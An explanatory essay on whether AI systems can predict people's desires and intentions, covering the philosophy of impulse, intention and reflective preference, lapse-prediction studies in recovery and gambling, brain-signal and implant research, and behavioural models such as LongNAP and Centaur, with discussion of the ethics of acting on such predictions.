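# AI systems that predict human desires and intentions: safety relevance and the ethics of acting on predicted impulses

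## What is predicted, and why it matters for safety

Some AI systems estimate what a person will want, choose or do before the person has decided or said anything about it. A video service ranks clips by the odds that a viewer will watch them. A recovery app estimates the chance that someone who has given up alcohol will drink tomorrow. In laboratories, researchers can predict some simple decisions from brain signals shortly before people report making them. These systems use different inputs, but they all estimate the probability that a particular person will do something.

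That probability has no effect until somebody uses it. Much of the trouble arises because people easily infer "she wants this" from "she will probably do this", and then decide to do it for her.

Suppose a person has decided to stop betting, and one night the assistant on their phone correctly predicts that, if left alone, they will open a betting app within five minutes. It is still unclear what they want, because "want" covers several states of mind that usually occur together but here do not.

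### Impulse, desire, intention and reflective preference

A desire is wanting to have or do something. An impulse is a short-lived urge to act that the person has not yet considered or endorsed. People can have either without much of the other. Someone may want for years to see an old friend but never feel a sudden urge to call. The same person may reach for their phone during a conversation and realise a second later that they have no interest in what is on it.

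The best evidence on this from daily life comes from *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), which collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults signalled at intervals for a week. The median desire had lasted 16 to 20 minutes. By that figure, an urge that began at 23:40 would be gone by about midnight, but nearly half of the reports concerned eating, drinking and sleep, so applying the figure to betting is a guess. People acted on 69.6% of the desires they did not try to resist, compared with 17.4% of those they did.

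An intention is a settled plan to act, which the person can still revise. The philosopher Michael Bratman did most to separate it from desire. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do, and that these plans coordinate their later conduct in a way that ordinary desires do not. A person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that they cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

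In Bratman's later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes from his 1987 book, intentions control conduct, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering and use them in further reasoning about means. Even a person's strongest desire may not be an intention, since it need not involve any commitment to act. People can also intend to do things they have no appetite for. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* gives the example of going to the dentist, which people "want" only in a weak sense that is compatible with finding the prospect repugnant.

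On Bratman's account, committing in advance is useful partly because people can foresee situations that will distort their deliberation. Richard Holton builds on this in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, where a resolution is an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. The decision to stop betting looks like a resolution of this kind. If so, the urge at 23:40 is not evidence that the person has changed their mind, because it is what they resolved to resist. But Holton does not think that every abandoned resolution is a failure. Someone who resolves on a whim to go two days without water, and finds the thirst far worse than expected, would merely be stubborn to carry on. The earlier decision therefore carries weight but is not automatically binding.

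The remaining target is reflective preference, which is what a person wants on consideration, including which of their own desires they want to act on. The idea owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and lecture notes from Pomona College explain his 1971 account. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, while a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt gives most importance to a stronger state, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He contrasts three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, the willing addict is delighted with the craving, and the "wanton" addict has no view on the matter.

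If the three people were drawn to a betting app instead of the drug, and all opened it at 23:45, a system trained on app openings could predict each person's behavior equally accurately. But the decent thing to do would differ in each case.

Intending to act on a desire does not mean that a person wants to have it. A smoker may plan to smoke in the evening, buy a packet on the way home, and still wish to be rid of the craving. Hofmann and colleagues asked people how strong each desire was and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and found no relationship between the two answers. This suggests that even a perfect measure of how badly someone wants something would not help a system tell whether they would rather not want it. Treating every urge as a temptation would also be a mistake, because 53.2% of the desires in the study did not conflict with the person's other goals at all.

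The Pomona notes raise two questions about a well-known weak point in Frankfurt's hierarchy: why one should stop at the second order, and whether a person might sometimes be freer acting on a first-order desire than on the wish to be without it. A man brought up to be ashamed of dancing, for example, may sincerely wish he did not want to dance. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt shifts in later articles towards asking which elements of the self a person identifies with wholeheartedly. For a phone assistant, a person's considered rejection of an urge is strong evidence of what they want, and probably the best available, but it can still be mistaken.

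### Predicting an act, inferring a desire, acting on the inference

Taken narrowly, the assistant's prediction is a claim about behaviour that will be true or false by 23:45. Three quantities determine how useful such a claim is.

Lead time is the time between the system's prediction and either the act or the person's awareness of deciding. Two weeks is enough time to book a therapist, while five minutes is only enough to show a message on a screen.

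The base rate is how common the predicted act is in the group being predicted. An assistant that makes a prediction every five minutes from 18:00 to midnight makes 504 a week. If people like this user open the app twice a week, a program that always predicted "no" would be right 99.6% of the time.

Individual lift is how much better a prediction is when it uses data about a specific person instead of only group averages or demographics. For example, group data is enough to predict that someone will bet more on match nights, but predicting that they will bet after an argument requires their own history.

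In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used four short phone surveys a day to predict drinking among 151 people in early recovery. They measured performance as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen 24-hour period with a lapse a higher risk score than one without, so 0.5 is a coin toss. The result was 0.91 for the next 24 hours and 0.85 for a 24-hour period two weeks later. Lapses occurred in about 7.7% of periods. The person's own past drinking was the most important input overall, and the models did noticeably worse on first lapses (0.78 to 0.79) than on later ones (0.87 to 0.94). That gap hints that individual data greatly improves prediction, but it doesn't measure the improvement, since people who lapse repeatedly may be easier to predict for other reasons as well.

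Prediction itself raises the ethical questions of whether the person agreed to the data collection and which people the system predicts less accurately. Wyant and colleagues found scores about 0.13 lower for participants who were not white or were Hispanic. There were only 20 such participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap close to that size would matter in practice.

Inferring a desire from the predicted act is a separate, less reliable step. The simplest theory of desire equates wanting something with being disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that this theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. A more careful version ties desire to what people believe their actions will achieve, but it still has trouble with a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault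 and, through nerves, serves that way. People can also have desires they don't act on, such as craving a mango but being unwilling to go to the shop. Our bettor might open the app out of habit, or to withdraw their remaining balance and close the account.

The alcohol studies get round this problem by asking people about their goals. *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, a 2025 study, counts a drink as a "lapse" because every participant had stated a goal of abstinence. Wyant and colleagues excluded one participant who did not keep that goal. Behavioural data alone could not have shown that a drink was unwanted; the participants had to say what they were trying to do. Somebody still has to decide whose account of a person's wishes prevails, and whether the person can see the inference and correct it. The inference also raises a privacy concern, because it may contain information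 that the person never disclosed to anyone.

Acting on an inference raises further questions about whether the person consented to being influenced, whose interests the action serves, and whether it works through the person's reasoning. Influence that bypasses or weakens that reasoning is manipulation. Mistakes can also do more harm when a system acts on them, for example when a false alarm freezes someone's bank card. Wyant and colleagues note that a system needs a cut-off between "will lapse" and "won't lapse" only when somebody must decide whether to intervene. They would rather inform people of their risk, whatever its level, and they warn that the label alone might do harm. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, a 2025 trial protocol, already pairs a model that predicts next-day lapses with AI-written support messages.

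### What the assistant could do at 23:40

The assistant has at least seven options.

- Do nothing. This leaves the person free to change their mind, and also leaves them alone with the urge they resolved against.
- Warn them, perhaps by repeating their own words about wanting to stop. Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues (2025), in *GamblingLess*, evaluated an app that offers gamblers support at the moment they need it, so this option already exists in some form. A warning also brings betting to mind. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Predictors of Gambling Episodes and Craving Using Ecological Momentary Assessment*, describe a study that gave smartwatches and daily surveys to 109 at-risk gamblers, with the aim of predicting their gambling episodes. They took the worry seriously enough to ask participants afterwards whether the frequent reminders had made them gamble more.
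- Ask whether they still want to stop. An answer is evidence that the predicted act cannot provide, although the person giving it may be in the grip of the urge.
- Block the app. The case for this is much stronger if the person requested it beforehand, in an advance instruction. Even then people find ways round. Surveys cited in *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, a study of Sweden's national scheme, found that people who breached their own exclusion most often did so at unlicensed casinos abroad.
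- Pre-load the app so that it opens instantly. A system built to save its user time would do this as a matter of course, treating the predicted act as a wish without anyone having decided that it was one.
- Sell the moment to an advertiser. Germany bars gambling advertising to people on its exclusion register, as *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* explains, but someone who has only made a private decision to stop is not on any register.
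- Tell a relative. The German scheme does let third parties report a gambler, and it gives the gambler a chance to submit a statement. A text message to a spouse at 23:41 gives no such chance, and it reports something that has not happened.

All seven rely on the same prediction, with the same accuracy. A better model would make each of them more effective, including the sale to the advertiser, but it would not help anyone choose among them.

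### Two senses of "safety-relevant"

People who call a capability safety-relevant may mean that it can do harm or that a safe system needs it. Predicting people's desires and intentions is safety-relevant in both senses, and people arguing about it misunderstand each other when each side has a different sense in mind.

The harms of predicting people's desires and intentions are manipulation, coercion and surveillance. Someone who knows when a person's resolve is weakest can make an offer at that moment. An employer or government that can predict what people will do can threaten them before they act. Making these predictions also requires ongoing monitoring of the people concerned.

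AI systems also need to predict what people want and feel to avoid harming them. An assistant that can send messages and spend money has to anticipate which actions its user would object to, because nobody can list them all in advance. A system talking with someone in distress has to notice it, often without being told. An assistant with no model of the bettor could not profit from their weak moment, but it would also have no reason to hold back a cheerful notification about free bets at 23:40.

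Gambling companies' records can be used both to protect customers and to keep them betting. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a 2026 review, covers models that score gamblers for risk of harm and, in the same group of studies, includes work on predicting churn, meaning which customers will leave. A good churn model would pick out people who have resolved to stop betting, and the operator could respond by offering them help or a bonus to keep playing. The harm models learn from proxies rather than clinical diagnoses, so the protective use may well rest on weaker evidence than the commercial one, where the company can see who left. Having both uses also makes this predictive ability hard to fit into capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which developers commit to extra safeguards, because a developer that trained it away would lose some of the protection along with the danger.

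## Predicting decisions from brain signals

The phone assistant makes predictions from behaviour, such as taps, times of day and past lapses. Brain recordings seem to offer stronger evidence, a sign of the decision that appears before the person has made it, or at least before they know about it.

When researchers report a brain signal "before the decision", they usually mean that it starts before the person says they first felt the urge to act. The lead time therefore depends on how accurately people can time their own urges. The type of act also matters, and nearly all of this work studies small movements that the person has already agreed to make.

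### Dating an urge

The standard method comes from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). Students watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm detected the start of the movement, while others on the scalp recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltage that large populations of neurons produce together.

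Before movements like these, the scalp voltage slowly drifts negative, a change neuroscientists call the readiness potential. When the five students with usable data reported no planning ahead, the drift began on average about 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. For roughly 350 milliseconds, then, the drift was under way but the students, by their own account, did not yet want to move.

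Libet and colleagues checked the accuracy of the reports by having the students report the time of a faint pulse on the hand in the same way. The students placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and they placed the movement itself about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the brain signal and the reported decision.

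A bigger problem for prediction is that the experiment did not predict any movements. The researchers could not measure the readiness potential reliably in a single trial, so they averaged 40 recordings, aligned to the moment the muscle became active. Every recording in the average ended in a movement, so the average cannot show how often the same drift occurs without one. Anyone who wanted to use the drift as a warning would need to know that first.

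Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to predict individual choices in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008). Their participants lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then picked out the letter that had been showing when they decided. By their reports, 88.6% of the decisions came within the last second before the press. The researchers trained a program to tell "left" from "right" by the local pattern of activity in each brain region. In the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, the pattern carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds.

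The prediction is weak, despite its ten-second lead. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a later review, puts the accuracy at 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even at 60% accuracy, a prediction provides only about 0.03 bits of information about a two-way choice, compared with one bit for certainty.

A result that small could occur without a hidden decision. If someone leans slightly towards the left button for a few seconds, a program that detects the lean will beat chance while the choice is still open. Medical Xpress (2008) quoted the research team as saying that they did not know where the final decision is made, or whether a person could still reverse what these regions had prepared.

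### Drift, and why the brain may not have decided yet

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed an explanation of the readiness potential that involves no early decision at all. They treat activity in the brain's movement areas as a running total, x, which changes in each short interval dt by

dx = (I − kx) dt + noise

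I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k sets how strongly the total leaks away as it grows. Without noise, the total would settle at I/k, just below the threshold for moving. Noise makes it fluctuate around that level, and the person moves when a fluctuation carries it over the threshold.

Libet lined up his recordings on the moment of movement and averaged them. Doing the same with many stretches of this wandering, lined up on the moment the total crosses the threshold, produces a smooth ramp. Each value stays close to the one before, so the total has usually been climbing just before it crosses. The average leaves out stretches in which the total climbed almost to the threshold and sank back. The ramp is real, but much of its apparent purpose comes from selecting only the stretches that ended in a crossing.

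To test this, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and set the model's parameters using only how long people waited before moving. With those same parameters, the simulated ramp closely matched the recorded readiness potential (r² = 0.96). They then interrupted people at random moments with a click that meant "press now". If activity wanders constantly, some clicks should come when it is near the threshold, and those presses should be fast. Before the fastest third of responses, the EEG was already more negative in the half second before the click, even though nobody could have predicted the click and prepared for it.

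The claim that the brain "has already decided" assumes that the decision happens when the readiness potential starts. On the drift account, nothing in particular happens then, and the commitment comes only when activity crosses the threshold. This is around 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge. Half a second earlier, the same activity might have fallen back, so there was no decision yet for the person to be unaware of.

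The drift account could be wrong or incomplete. Schurger and colleagues claim only to have shown that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues later found in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* that EEG recordings become more alike across trials as a self-initiated action approaches. That looks more like consistent preparation than pure chance, and the drift model can reproduce it only with the extra assumption that the noise shrinks before the action. Even so, a person can be preparing to move without being committed to moving.

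A separate objection doesn't depend on the model. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move, and only the exact moment was open. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, some recent experiments seem to find no readiness potential before deliberate choices, as opposed to arbitrary ones. It is therefore doubtful that results from people choosing an arbitrary moment to flex a finger carry over to someone deciding whether to break a resolution about betting.

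The drift account still allows some prediction. When activity is near the threshold, a movement is more likely to follow soon, whether or not the person has decided anything, and a device that tracks the activity can use this to predict movement. But because the activity drifts, it will also come close to the threshold many times without crossing it. Schurger and colleagues expect the resulting false alarms to limit any device that infers an intention to move from slow fluctuations like these.

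### Cancelling a predicted movement

*Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) describes a "duel" between ten people and a computer that addresses how many false alarms such predictions produce and how late a person can still cancel a movement. Participants tried to press a foot button while a light was green and had to hold still if it turned red. In the first stage, it turned red at random. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell two kinds of recording apart, on the 1.2 seconds of EEG before each movement and the 1.2 seconds before each trial began. From then on, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected a coming movement. Before the last stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

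| How the trial ended | Random red light | Computer predicting | Computer predicting, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after it turned red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Leg muscle started, press abandoned | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Light turned red, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

The prediction clearly worked, and trying to be unpredictable made no difference. But the computer turned the light red in about two thirds of trials, and people visibly moved in only 51 to 57% of those. That figure is a rough positive predictive value, the share of a system's alarms that are correct. It is probably too low, because some people may have been about to move and stopped in time. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a 2016 overview by the same research group, reports that a second, independent EEG sign of movement preparation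 appeared in the ambiguous trials, so at least some of them were early cancellations, though the number is unknown.

The timing of the red light makes the result less impressive as prediction but more interesting as evidence about people's control over their movements. In most of the trials where people pressed despite a red light, the light came on after the leg muscle became active, so the computer was detecting a movement already under way. When the light came on in the last 200 milliseconds or so before the muscle became active, people often started to move and then stopped. When it came on earlier, they hardly ever moved.

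In 40% of the later trials, the computer only logged its prediction and left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before movement. This suggests that the computer could sometimes predict a movement that early, and that people who got the signal in time cancelled the movement.

Schultze-Kraft puts the point of no return, after which a person can no longer cancel a movement, at about 200 milliseconds before the movement begins. *Probing for Intentions* uses a different method and gives about 130. Both estimates fall well after the readiness potential begins. The Berlin group concludes that systems should not trigger any critical action from such a signal, because acting early takes away the person's chance to reconsider. If people can call off a foot movement until a fifth of a second beforehand, a prediction made five minutes before someone opens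 a betting app is far from certain.

### Recording from inside the brain

Scalp electrodes average the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Implanted brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain activity and turn it into commands or estimates of mental state, can pick up the firing of small groups of neurons. Roughly 90 people have received implants to control assistive technology over the past two decades, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025). Most were paralysed, and most of the devices record from the motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles.

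Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, used a typical set-up to decode the hand movements that a man with tetraplegia was attempting. An array of 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex recorded nearby neurons. Before each session, the researchers asked him to attempt to open or close his right hand. They knew which movement he was attempting at each moment, so they could label the recordings and train a decoder, the program that translates neural activity into commands. It detected 89.2% of the requested hand closings and never classified one as an opening. When the decoder's output crossed a threshold, electrical stimulation of his forearm closed his hand.

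Because a machine now linked intention to movement, the researchers could close the man's hand when he had not meant to, or block the stimulation when he had. He used a clock like Libet's to report when he felt each intention. On average, the neurons in his motor cortex began to respond 14 milliseconds after the moment he reported, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds. So in this part of this one man's brain, the signal gave essentially no advance warning of the felt intention.

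The same experiment also casts some doubt on using a clock to time intentions. When his hand moved, the man dated his intention to 597 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers blocked the movement, he dated it to 796 milliseconds before the hand would have moved. An event after the intention had shifted his report by about 200 milliseconds, as long as the whole interval between urge and movement in Libet's study. Noel and colleagues caution that his injury and long practice with the device may have affected his sense of timing. But if other people's reports are this flexible too, it means very little that a brain signal precedes reported awareness by one or two hundred milliseconds.

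### Nancy Smith's piano

Signals from the posterior parietal cortex, which lies behind the motor cortex and takes part in planning, give longer lead times. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down after a car crash in 2008, had implants in both regions. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the BCI turned her brain activity into notes, and she could play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". To her the piano seemed to be playing itself. "It just seemed like it knew the tune," she said. Richard Andersen, the Caltech neuroscientist who led the trial, told Scientific American that the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to.

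This result is easy to overstate, because Smith had already chosen to play and knew what came next. The device acted before she tried to strike each key, but she already intended to play the tune, in Bratman's sense of having a settled plan.

Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) interpret their own parietal recordings in much the same way in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, a study from Andersen's group. They found activity that encoded a movement decision before the participant was aware of it, but they traced this activity to the participant's earlier choice to take part in the experiment. They describe it as "fulfilling, not predetermining, choice".

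They also found that this activity was enough to start a BCI movement before the participant intended to begin, and that suitable algorithms could realign the movement with awareness. Engineers can therefore partly decide how early a device acts, either by using the early signal for speed or by making the device wait.

Parietal recordings contain information about much more than planned movements. In another experiment by Andersen's team, a BCI user played blackjack while the researchers recorded from the parietal cortex. Some neurons responded to the value of the cards, others responded to the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. Of the implant studies, this one is the closest to our example of the bettor, but detecting activity during a decision is not the same as predicting the decision.

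Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded from the motor and parietal cortex of two people with tetraplegia while they either intended hand actions or watched them. The motor cortex strongly encoded what the participants intended and responded only weakly to what they saw. The parietal cortex also linked the actions they observed to goals. A parietal decoder may therefore detect plans earlier, but it will probably have more difficulty separating what its user intends to do from what the user sees someone else doing.

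### Inner speech and unnoticed mistakes

Speech implants usually require the person to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with severe paralysis. In 2025 a Stanford team built one that could also decode inner speech, the silent words people use when they read or think to themselves. *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (Yuste, 2025) reports 74% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, in a study of four paralysed patients. The implant gets about one word in four wrong, but it is accurate enough to be very useful to someone who cannot talk.

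An inner-speech decoder could say aloud something that the person meant to keep private. Ars Technica's *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues* (2025) reports that the team designed a "mental privacy" safeguard for this reason. The decoder stays off until the person silently thinks a chosen phrase, which works as a password.

Inner speech is conscious, so it does not precede awareness, but it might still reveal a plan before anyone else could know of it. However, people consider many actions in inner speech that they never take. Someone lying awake may think "I could just open the app", then "no", and then "only to look". A perfect transcript would contain all three thoughts, and the person might not yet know which one they will act on.

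Synchron, a New York company, makes a brain implant that sits in a blood vessel at the surface of the motor cortex. Users choose options on a screen by imagining moving a foot. In unpublished work, the company's researchers say they can decode an error signal just before someone selects an option they did not intend, and slightly before the person notices the mistake. The company has given no accuracy figures, so the claim is hard to assess.

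If the result holds up, the other signals above help predict what a person will do, while this one indicates that what they are about to do is not what they meant to do. It may detect slips but not temptation, so it might not help the phone assistant, even though it seems to provide the information the assistant lacks. Someone who gives in at 23:45 intends to open the betting app and taps it correctly, so there may be no error for the implant to detect, however much they regret it by midnight.

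### Headsets, and the shortage of labelled brains

Very few people have brain implants, but many thousands already use consumer headsets. Most of these headsets record EEG through electrodes in a headband or headphones, placed for looks and comfort as much as for signal quality. They estimate broad states such as alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety, usually as a continuously updated score.

Even broad mental states are harder to read outside the laboratory. Schultze-Kraft's thesis also reports a study of ten people doing a task that mimicked factory work. EEG distinguished levels of mental workload with more than 90% accuracy when the program had labelled examples to learn from, and 82% when it had none. But *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* explains why these figures may not hold in everyday life. The alpha rhythm, a common marker of workload, weakens as workload rises in visual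 tasks but strengthens in some non-visual ones. Strong alpha in a driver could therefore mean low workload while they watch the road, or high workload while they try to remember an address.

EEG can sometimes identify a specific intention. In *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, Salvaris and Haggard (2014) could tell with over 83% accuracy whether people intended to move the left or the right hand. However, the twelve participants had trained for the task, and the program relied on a cue to determine when to analyze the signal.

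A headset worn at home gets no cue. If it checked every 10 milliseconds, as the computer in the duel did, it would make about 2.2 million checks between 18:00 and midnight. Neighbouring checks overlap, so they are far from independent. But even one false alarm a minute would mean 360 in an evening, while the wearer opens the app only once or twice a week.

A headset might show a person's reaction to something. The neuroethicist Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that EEG can detect small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something, and that these could reveal how their attention relates to it. A company could perhaps learn that a betting advert had caught someone's attention, which is commercially valuable but far less than knowing what they will do next. Yuste, who campaigns for legal protection of brain data, worries that wearable devices will eventually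 decode thoughts more generally, and cites recent work on decoding language with EEG caps. However, the 74% figure for inner speech comes from electrodes inside the cortex, so it is weak evidence of what a headband can do.

The people building brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) disagree about how far this will go. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, predicts that combining brain data with other digital data will increasingly allow inferences about people's inner lives, and that a BCI could then respond to wants that may be subconscious. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is sceptical. She says that training data limits what a BCI can decode, and that this data is hard to get.

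Shanechi is working on the problem by training large models on thousands of hours of recordings from many people, hoping they will work across different brains. That could reduce how much data each new user has to provide, but it helps less with labeling the data. Researchers can ask a man to close his hand 50 times and know what he was trying to do each time, but they can't ask him to have 50 sincere urges to break a promise to himself. If the urges come on their own, somebody still has to mark when each one began and whether he wanted it.

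## Predicting decisions from behaviour and language

Behaviour is easier to label than brain activity, because a system can make a prediction, wait, and check what the person did. Phones and computers provide this feedback all day without manual labelling, and large language models can learn from it once software has converted on-screen events into text descriptions.

In studies so far, models that learn from one person's device records clearly benefit from the personal data, but models that imitate a person from a long questionnaire seem to benefit surprisingly little, even when their reported accuracy looks high.

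### The next two minutes on a phone

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) describe LongNAP, a model they built to predict what a particular person will do next on their phone. They used phone screen recordings from an earlier project, selecting 20 adults who used their phones for at least an hour every day. The data contains 1.9 million screenshots from four weeks in March and April 2021, covering 1,837 hours of use.

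First, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, went through the screenshots in batches of 60 and wrote a short description of each thing the person did, with about as much detail as "clicked the Downloads folder". This produced 359,219 labelled actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds.

LongNAP reads the last 16 actions, or about four minutes of phone use, and predicts the next eight, or about two minutes. In the first of two passes, it writes a very short guess about what is going on and uses it as a query to search a memory of earlier observations of the same person, stored with the reasoning the model produced at the time. In the second pass, it revises the guess using the search results, then lists eight actions.

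The researchers give the example of someone who has just received reviews of a research paper. The system first makes a generic guess that the person may revise the paper. It then searches earlier notes and finds that this person puts off writing, delegates to co-authors and prefers to reach them on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It finally predicts that the person will look through their experiment results and then message their co-authors on Slack.

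During training, LongNAP made four attempts at each prediction. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did, and the training algorithm adjusted LongNAP to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reasoning behind the best attempt went into the memory for later use.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP's average score was 0.38, and 17.1% of its predicted sequences scored at least 0.5. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's history in its prompt, averaged 0.27. The researchers measured LongNAP's confidence by drawing 20 predictions for the same moment and checking how similar they were. In the most confident tenth of cases, 25.9% scored at least 0.5.

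A score of 0.5 roughly means that the prediction got the gist, with the same main actions as the actual sequence but possibly different details or order. In one example, the model predicted that someone would open a dashboard of experiment results, adjust a chart and inspect some figures. The person opened the dashboard, clicked on a particular chart and switched to another program, and the judge gave the prediction 0.6. A prediction of music videos on YouTube for a similar work session scored 0. By this standard, LongNAP got the gist about one time in six, and even its most confident predictions missed it about three times in four. One in six is still far better than guessing, given how many things a person could do next on a phone.

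Some people were much easier to predict than others. One participant used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. LongNAP scored 0.46 for this person, its joint best result, but Gemini scored 0.42. Training on the individual's data helped far more for a participant who looked at houses during the day and moved between social media apps at night, raising the score from 0.24 to 0.39.

The study also allows a rough estimate of individual lift. For five of the participants, the researchers compared a model trained on ten other people with models trained on each participant's own data. The shared model averaged about 0.26, and the personal models about 0.38. The true lift over group data may be larger, because the shared model could still search each person's own history when predicting.

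The scores warrant some caution. The judge that graded the tests also supplied the training reward, so LongNAP may have become good at satisfying that particular judge. Two of the researchers also compared outputs by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its pairings, which partly eases this concern. The labels are imperfect too. The phone data had only screenshots, and in a trial on computer recordings, the labelling software scored only 0.60 against descriptions written by people when it had screenshots but no record of clicks and keystrokes. Some of the model's apparent misses may therefore be labelling errors. The researchers also ran out of budget before all the models had stopped improving.

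The average score is of limited use for our bettor because it mostly reflects routine actions such as checking messages, and opening a betting app twice a week hardly affects it. The alcohol models of Wyant and colleagues are probably a better guide, since they predicted one specific act from a history that included the same act. LongNAP would also give very little warning at its current setting of about two minutes, but the team has already connected it to a simple assistant that carries out the actions it predicts.

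### Choices in psychology experiments

Another way to predict people's choices is to train one model on data from many people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, written out as text. Given a participant's instructions and everything they have done so far in the session, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

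The researchers measured performance by the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. On participants held out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64), and the specialised models gave it about 57% (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57).

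Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it also predicted choices well when another study presented the same task as a story about magic carpets. It improved on Llama even in logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

Critics mostly objected to the idea that Centaur's predictions reveal how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully does not amount to explaining it, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady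 (2025) reports in *Science* that, according to critics, Centaur can recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed.

Another criticism is harder to ignore, even for someone who only wants good predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fitted human choices best. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. In both versions, Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four.

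They conclude that Centaur relies partly on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers. It does not rely on them entirely, since its predictions were better with the original text than with any altered version.

This is a serious flaw in a theory of the mind. It can help with prediction, because people often repeat past choices, but it can also cause errors when their situation changes. Suppose the bettor has placed a bet every night for a year and decided this morning to stop. A model that relies heavily on the sequence of past choices may give a bet tonight much the same probability as it gave one last night, even if the text mentions the decision to stop.

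Centaur also contains little information about individuals. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects individual differences such as age, personality and socioeconomic status. The model learns about a particular person only from their earlier choices in the same session.

Much of the same team has since tested a wider range of models on a larger dataset, Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. This post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant, but in almost every direct comparison it made the model worse at predicting what people did.

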